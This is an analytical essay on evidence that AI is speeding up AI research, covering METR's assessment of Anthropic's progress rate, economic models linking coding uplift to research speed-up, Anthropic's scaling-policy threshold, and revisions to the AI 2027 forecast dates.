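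Six hours of agent time per human hour is far less than 900 times the labour. But if METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October, and that most of the acceleration came from AI, the most cautious of the five researchers was probably too cautious.

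## METR's assessment of research speed inside Anthropic

If AI makes researchers several times as productive, their company should produce better models sooner. METR looked for signs of this in Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This is the most direct outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI progress, but it covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

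### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on training compute, staffing, the use of AI, and benchmark scores for both released and unreleased models. METR neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores.

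Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse requests for data and redact anything that wasn't already public. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

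METR could tell readers where its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen. Readers can't see the estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, the details of bottlenecks or the forecasts for future models. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the part METR was allowed to make public. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

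### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark that was hard in 2024 is often saturated by 2026, so a single test usually can't show the pace of progress over the whole period. METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one scale. AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

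In its simplest form, the method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's capability, C, exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model 10 points more capable scores 73%, and one 30 points more capable scores 95%. A model from 2024 and one from 2026 can be compared even if they have no test in common, as long as models from 2025 took both the older and the newer tests.

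The method works less well when models score near the top of a benchmark. In the same example, a model 40 points above the benchmark's difficulty scores 98%, only about three percentage points more than one 30 points above. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which mostly affects the newest models, the ones that matter most for judging whether progress has sped up.

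The result also depends on how the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Suppose a model's score rises from 90% to 95%. The improvement is small if the newly solved tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, and large if they are much harder. The scores alone may not be enough to tell which is true, so recent progress can look larger or smaller depending on the assumptions used.

### Estimating the acceleration

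One can estimate the speed of progress by plotting these capability scores for the leading models by date and fitting a line whose slope may change in October 2025. The acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one. For models Anthropic never released, METR could use the date most of the company's staff got access.

Anthropic calculated in spring 2026 that its best models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year. If that was the earlier rate, a 1.9-fold acceleration would mean about 26 points a year.

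| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about task difficulty. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. All the alternatives show some acceleration, but at 1.1 it would hardly matter. METR's overall judgement therefore rests partly on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on its team agreed with it.

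METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic's trend would be a better guide to real ability than the combined trend. But the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had been behind its competitors and was catching up.

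### Other explanations for the faster trend

Zinner notes in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (2026) that Anthropic's own reports had suggested a one-time jump caused by a single exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, putting it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above the trend.

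After a one-time jump, later models should improve at the old pace from a higher starting point. If progress has become faster, the best models should move further and further ahead of the old trend. Mowshowitz grants that one can make a case for a jump from the public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, to 1.9. METR concluded more cautiously that the unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible than a jump.

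The possibility that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025 is harder to dismiss. In that case, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration, and METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

Even if AI progress has accelerated, that doesn't show that AI is doing more of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers invented. But the arrival of reasoning models alone probably can't explain what METR found, because Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, during METR's baseline period.

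### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the faster pace. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate based on interviews and internal evidence, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate.

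Taken literally, the estimate means that other factors alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raised it from there to 2 times. AI would then have sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7, somewhat less than the headline figure.

In an interview, one researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people didn't bother with some experiments, but that with AI they test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI. The informal estimates of a twelvefold gain came from Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

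Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate of AI's share is too high. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute, which is a different thing from the training compute that METR ruled out. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

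If AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company also doubles its experiment compute, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have made progress only about 1.46 times as fast, so AI directly accounts for a little less than half of the gain. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, and says this doesn't depend on the exact equation.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI deserves some of the credit for what the chips made possible. But separating AI's contribution from that of the chips still matters for predicting future research speed, because better agents would help less if the company couldn't keep adding chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further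 acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR dealt with a possible limit on chips.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic had already committed to watching for this kind of acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that.

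The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would have taken two at the baseline rate. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. For the baseline, Anthropic uses both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues.

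In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean something like 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

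METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic's position then changed within days. On 2 November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on its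 observations of current models.

These statements are compatible, because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expected acceleration makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going while people were building the models, so a company that waited for a clear trend would act too late. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

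Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also calls for stronger security, systematic tests of whether models are aligned, and risk reports subject to outside review. The policy makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

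### Who was surprised

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold on observed progress. She is alarmed partly because doubling overall progress would require much more than a twofold uplift to research labour. Her reading of the threshold is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, but it would be weaker if the baseline was unusually slow, because Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the company's fastest sustained progress.

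The result was surprising partly because earlier estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and by about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of writing. A 1.6-times speed-up in engineering would normally speed up overall progress by less than that. Given METR's result, either AI became much more useful within about half a year, the earlier estimate was too low, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

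Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that other people, including METR, were surprised. He changed his views only slightly, because people inside the companies had long been saying that AI was speeding up their research. He notes that about six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The company's own staff seem to have been less certain. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive.

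Brinsa mainly objects to those redactions. An unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public is still judging the previous one. If each generation arrives sooner, outsiders have less time to respond, and any delay in publishing the evidence matters more.

### Well-specified tasks and the engineer's job

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far benchmark gains carry over to wider abilities. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest for developers to use in reinforcement learning, so a company could double its pace on them while its models improved much more slowly at judging which experiment to run.

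The index also measures finished models, not the work behind them. It can show that Anthropic's research is producing results sooner, but that is evidence about research engineering only if agents helped cause the change, and the evidence that they did is mostly in the interviews and the redacted material. The researcher's remark about experiments that once took a day or two to implement describes the same kind of job as the engineer's work on Monday. If such jobs now take so little effort that people no longer skip them, agents have changed how research engineers work. The remark doesn't show that agents can notice a suspicious count in a data pipeline or decide whether a result will hold up in a larger run.

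METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR mostly describes AI helping people do research. If METR is right about the cause, AI progress can speed up considerably while a company still needs its research engineers, and forecasters who expect faster progress only after an Automated Coder arrives would expect it too late.

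## How a coding speed-up becomes a research speed-up

A speed-up in coding produces a smaller speed-up in AI progress. Coding is only part of a researcher's work, researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better algorithms are only one source of better models. In the simplest economic model, making coding ten times faster makes a researcher less than twice as fast. One estimate is that doubling the overall pace of progress, as METR thinks Anthropic roughly has, takes a four- to tenfold uplift to research labour. But the answer depends heavily on experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas, and outsiders know little about that.

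### The part that stays slow

Suppose a share s of a researcher's work is coding, and AI makes coding k times faster. A job that used to take one day now takes 1 − s of a day for everything else and s/k for the coding, so the researcher's speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If coding takes up half of a ten-hour job and becomes 10 times faster, the job takes five and a half hours, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the job would still take five hours, so the overall speed-up can't exceed 2 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

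The uplift depends much more on how many kinds of work AI can do than on how fast it does them. When s is 0.5, raising k from 10 to 100 increases the uplift only from 1.8 to 1.98. Keeping k at 10 and raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 increases it from 1.8 to 3.6. For the research engineer described earlier, that increase in s is roughly the difference between an agent that only writes her code and one that can also work out why her model is learning too slowly.

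*AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to all knowledge work. The largest possible gain is fivefold if people must still do a fifth of the work, and tenfold if they must do a tenth. But published estimates of that fraction come from studies of how people spend their time now, not of how much work they will always have to do. A finding that researchers spend half their time coding therefore doesn't establish a permanent twofold limit. Chan and colleagues add that a single human activity, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back a process that AI has otherwise taken over. Automating that activity could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing measures of how much of the work AI does.

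### Doing more of what has become cheap

The formula assumes that researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportions. But an engineer who used to think for a day about which of two ideas to test can now have an agent code both, replacing some of her thinking with code. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one thing can replace another. It is 0 for things that are useful only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes, and high for near-equivalents like butter and margarine.

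If researchers divide their time as well as possible, their uplift is

U = (s·k^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)),

where s is the share of time they spent coding before AI. With σ = 0 this is the simple formula again. At σ = 1 it needs a limit, which is U = k^s. The table shows what happens when s is one half and coding becomes ten times faster.

| σ | Researcher uplift | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift if coding took no time |
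|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 9% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 24% | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | 91% | No limit |

So the same tenfold speed-up in coding could make a researcher 1.8 to 5.5 times as fast, depending on a number that nobody knows for AI research.

### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, found a partial way around this by starting from how much more code people produce instead of how much faster they write it. Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in code per person. Kwa asked what that implies about researchers, assuming that the new code is as good as the old and that AI helps only with code.

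The amount of code depends on how fast coding is and on how much time people choose to spend on it. In the model above, if M is the rise in code output,

M = k^σ / U^(σ−1).

With M = 8 and s = 0.5, the uplift hardly depends on σ. It is 2.75 at σ = 0.5, 2.83 (the square root of 8) at σ = 1, and 2.91 at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, coding must have become 23 times faster, and researchers spend only 17% of their time on it, which frees hours for other work. At σ = 2, coding is only 4.8 times faster, but researchers spend 83% of their time on it. An eightfold rise in code output rules out σ = 0, because with fixed proportions researchers could at most double their code output and still have time for the other work it requires.

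When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than throwaway code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central guess is about 2.5, meaning that every researcher does everything about 2.5 times as fast. That is worth more than having 2.5 times as many researchers, because a larger group would have to coordinate and would sometimes duplicate work.

Kwa points out that this robustness is partly a coincidence, because σ matters least when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. Anthropic has since reported a rise of more than 45-fold. In the same equations, that gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and about 12 if σ is 2. The estimate also depends on s, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa set at one half but said was substantially uncertain. Eight times the code implies an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

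The assumption that new lines are as good as old ones is the easiest to challenge, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' changes were about 1.8 times as long with AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for that lowers Kwa's uplift estimate to about 2. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase, because code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, to 8 times by spring 2026.

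Researchers may also write barely useful code, like the dashboard described earlier, and some may write more code because working with agents is fun. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, thought these objections could defeat the argument. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Under the square-root rule, that implies an uplift of 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 that spring.

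Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised further doubts. One thought AI might write 50% to 100% more lines for similar functions, counting its superfluous tests. Another pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code is probably for products such as Claude Code, which can help the business without speeding up research. The same commenter noted that Kwa's argument can be reversed. Kwa assumes that researchers use their time well, and infers from how much code they write that code must be a fairly good substitute for other work. Someone sure that code is a poor substitute could infer instead that researchers are wasting time on it.

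These objections could easily bring the estimate below 2, but probably not close to 1. Even Rush's figures imply a considerable gain, without counting any help from AI with reading, planning or analysis.

### Whether chips hold research back

A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments. To allow for this, Kwa calculates research speed with the same formula as Tadepalli, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. If experiment compute stays the same, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed requires an uplift of about 3.5. This may be why Anthropic said in April that its overall acceleration was well short of a doubling, while its staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity.

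Some people think chips limit progress much more than this formula implies. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research needs both ideas and data from experiments, and that more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other. They note that, among the software fields they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress. For a rough estimate of σ, they use a study of American manufacturing that put it at 0.7 between labour and capital.

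The next table applies the same kind of model to labour and compute, with equal weights and compute held fixed. The limits are lower than in the first table because researchers can shift their time between tasks, but a company can't convert spare labour into compute.

| σ between labour and compute | Pace of algorithmic progress with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
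|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

With ten times the labour, which is near the top of current estimates for Anthropic, moving σ from 0.7 to 1 raises the pace only from 2.4 to 3.2. With a thousand times the labour, the same change raises it from 4.5 to 32. The dispute about chips therefore matters much more for what happens after AI takes over research than for what coding agents are doing now.

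Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is weak and that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) addressed the question directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* According to Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu concluded that labour and compute are complements in frontier experiments. More researchers are therefore of limited use without more chips.

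People inside the companies often say something similar. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the team would be about five times faster with ten times the compute. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, that would give compute a weight of 0.7 in a formula like Greenblatt's and leave only 0.3 for labour. The guess was offhand, but the result is a long way from 0.45. Tadepalli quotes an Anthropic researcher, interviewed by METR, who said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were.

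Sceptics also ask why such rich companies hadn't hired more engineers if engineering were the limit. This objection is weaker because no company could hire engineers who work around the clock at ten times human speed, and those are much more useful than a larger number of ordinary ones.

### More experiments from the same chips

The main reply to the sceptics is that better engineering can get more experiments out of each chip. If an agent makes a training script 1.5 times as fast, the same chips can run 1.5 times as many experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, that would raise the gain from 1.77-fold, with faster researchers alone, to about 2.1-fold. Agents can also save compute by catching a bug before a long run starts or stopping a run that has clearly failed.

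Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, makes this argument and responds to the objection that small experiments may teach researchers little, so that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run fell over a decade, but algorithms didn't improve more slowly. This is a good answer to the claim that progress depends entirely on very large experiments, though more of them might still have helped.

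Davidson also distrusts the figure from manufacturing. The studies behind it typically cover variations of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, and they count additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, since a factory with too many workers for its machines eventually reorganises. Fast AI workers might reorganise in weeks. After considering what abundant labour could do, he finds it implausible that unlimited labour would speed up algorithmic progress less than tenfold. His best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1.

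Greenblatt went further in a comment, arguing that this kind of formula gives a low ceiling only if one assumes that labour and compute happen to be in balance today. He imagined a company with today's chips and one slow employee called Bob. A sceptic there could use the same kind of formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob, but real companies with the same chips are already far more than four times as fast.

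In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than most outsiders had estimated. This is evidence against the idea that progress comes mainly from ever-larger final training runs. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and finding those algorithms may have taken a huge number of experiments.

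The supply of chips isn't fixed, either. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so the total doesn't show how much went to experiments.

### Working backwards from a doubling

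All these models start with AI's effect on researchers and calculate how much it speeds up progress. In November 2026, Cotra worked backwards, asking how much AI must boost research labour if it has doubled the overall pace of progress.

Cotra measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. AI speeds up only the algorithms, so they must improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms normally provide a share a of progress, they must improve (1 + a)/a times as fast, which is 3 times if a is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3. Kaplan's statement suggests the lower half of that range, since algorithms need less of a speed-up when they contribute more of the progress.

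Next she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. If compute stays on its previous trend, the pace of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips made up for this and kept progress steady. At double the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but the company can't hire much faster than before, so AI's uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about tenfold after several months, though she calls that very uncertain.

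The table shows how much each assumption matters. The first row assumes that algorithms provide two thirds of progress, that labour and compute have equal weight with σ = 1, and that experiment compute has kept to its old trend. Each other row changes one assumption. No row allows for ideas getting harder to find, which would raise the required uplift.

| Assumption changed | Uplift to labour needed for a doubling |
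|---|---|
| None | 6.3 times |
| Algorithms provide half of progress | 9 times |
| Algorithms provide all of it | 4 times |
| AI sped up overall progress only 1.7 times, as METR's 80% estimate implies | About 4 times |
| σ is 0.7 | About 12 times |
| σ is 0.5 | No uplift is enough |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3, as the Gemini researcher's guess implies | 21 times |
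| Experiment compute rose above its trend by the same factor as labour | 2.5 times |

The answer depends most on the assumptions about experiment compute. It ranges from 4 to 9 when we change how much algorithms contribute, but from 2.5 to 21 when we change how much research depends on chips or how many chips it received. Some of those changes to the chip assumptions make the doubling impossible.

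The last row is close to what Tadepalli thinks a sensible company would do. He calculates that this splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for the extra compute. He assumes that each additional chip costs no more than the existing ones. If chips get much more expensive as the company uses more, it will add fewer and AI's share will be larger. Anthropic's rapid spending growth doesn't settle this, because its compute was already growing very fast before AI sped up its researchers, and only growth beyond that trend would count.

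The range is so wide that the closeness of Cotra's tenfold figure to the informal twelvefold one from Anthropic's staff only weakly supports either. If experiment compute did grow in step with labour, an uplift of about 2.5 could have been enough to double progress, which is what Kwa had estimated in July from code alone.

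## Forecast dates and how they were revised

The AI 2027 team uses evidence like this to forecast dates, and has revised them several times. In April 2025, two of its forecasters gave medians of 2028 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, meaning the dates by which they thought it was as likely as not to have arrived. In December 2025 the team moved its dates for full coding automation later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier twice. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the team forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone also requires good judgement about what to research, so the November revision was larger than it looks from the years alone.

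### Two methods in April 2025

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have the superhuman coder arrive in 2027 because they thought that was the single most likely year. They afterwards added a note that their median dates were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year can easily be years before its median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the rapid phase of AI progress had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

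Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One was to extend the trend in METR's time horizons until it reached the length a superhuman coder would need. In March 2025 the longest horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. They had to guess the required horizon. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

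Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each that is six years, which would put the superhuman coder in 2031. But both forecasters' simulations gave a median of 2027. They assumed that AI would already be speeding up research along the way, and they gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case n doublings take

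4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

For 16 doublings this is about 37 months, and it never exceeds 45 months however large n is. With that doubling time, agents would reach any horizon, even 1,200 years, by the end of 2028, so the guess about the required horizon hardly affected the results of these simulations. Lifland and Jurkovic made this assumption because, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects. They acknowledged that this might not hold for AI.

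Their other method started by forecasting when agents would saturate RE-Bench, which they defined as averaging 1.5 on five of its seven problems, a score that would beat about 95% of human attempts. The best agent at the time scored roughly 0.6, and an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. RE-Bench covers only small, clean problems, so they listed the gaps that would remain, such as large codebases and vague instructions, guessed how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, and added up the months.

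FutureSearch used the same method but got a median of 2032, compared with Lifland's 2028. Both used the same range of dates for saturation, so the difference comes from the gaps. Lifland's median guesses for them add up to about 42 months and FutureSearch's to about 75, although adding medians gives only a rough total. FutureSearch allowed less time than Lifland for agents to learn to handle month-long tasks (13 months compared with 18), but far more for several of the other gaps, above all for working without tests from a vague description.

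After considering factors outside the models, Jurkovic settled on 2028, Lifland on 2030 and FutureSearch on 2033. FutureSearch's 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050, so even the forecaster with the latest date saw roughly a one-in-ten chance of arrival by the scenario's date.

### Later dates in December 2025

Lifland changed his models in May 2025 after receiving feedback, and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030. He and Jurkovic later disclosed a bug in how the program estimated AI's help to research in the years before the superhuman coder. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast now and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the milestone arrives. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the excess over 1 should grow at a constant percentage rate, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there it would be 0.87, for a speed-up of 1.87. The program instead interpolated between 1.1 and 8.5 and got 3.06.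 The bug made the model's median about nine months too early.

In December the team replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. It still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but over effective compute instead of calendar time. Progress in the model therefore slows if companies can't keep adding chips and accelerates if AI speeds up research. Once coding is fully automated, the model tracks how quickly AI gains research taste, and then how quickly AI improves itself. The team runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

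The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. AI Futures says that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. The date moved by years on nearly the same evidence, so it depends heavily on how the model is built. Lifland had already suspected this, and had put his own 2025 median more than a year later than his model's. In December he again added more than a year to the model's forecast, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

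| Forecast made | Milestone | Median dates | Main stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 | Less help from AI before full coding automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Agentic coding improved faster than expected |
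| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, according to all the authors | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The Automated Coder is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, so the first two rows understate how far the forecasts moved back.

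### Earlier dates in 2026

By April 2026, newly tested models had continued the faster trend in time horizons that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's change alone takes 15 months off the time needed for ten doublings, which would raise the horizon from two hours to a working year. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, which shortens the forecast by about six more months. AI Futures also cited the growth in Claude Code's revenue and gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was near.

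The August revision was small, but it changed the method. The earlier method relied on time horizons, which was a serious weakness because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added one method that extrapolates the growth in coding uplift and another that extrapolates the leading company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

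### The uplift model worked through

A simple version of the uplift method has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo gave these medians. AI currently makes coding at leading companies twice as fast. The excess over 1 doubles every five months. When coding uplift reaches 20, the company has an Automated Coder. If d is the doubling time, the wait is

d × log₂((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1)).

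The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about four and a quarter doublings and takes about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Doublings | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
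| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |

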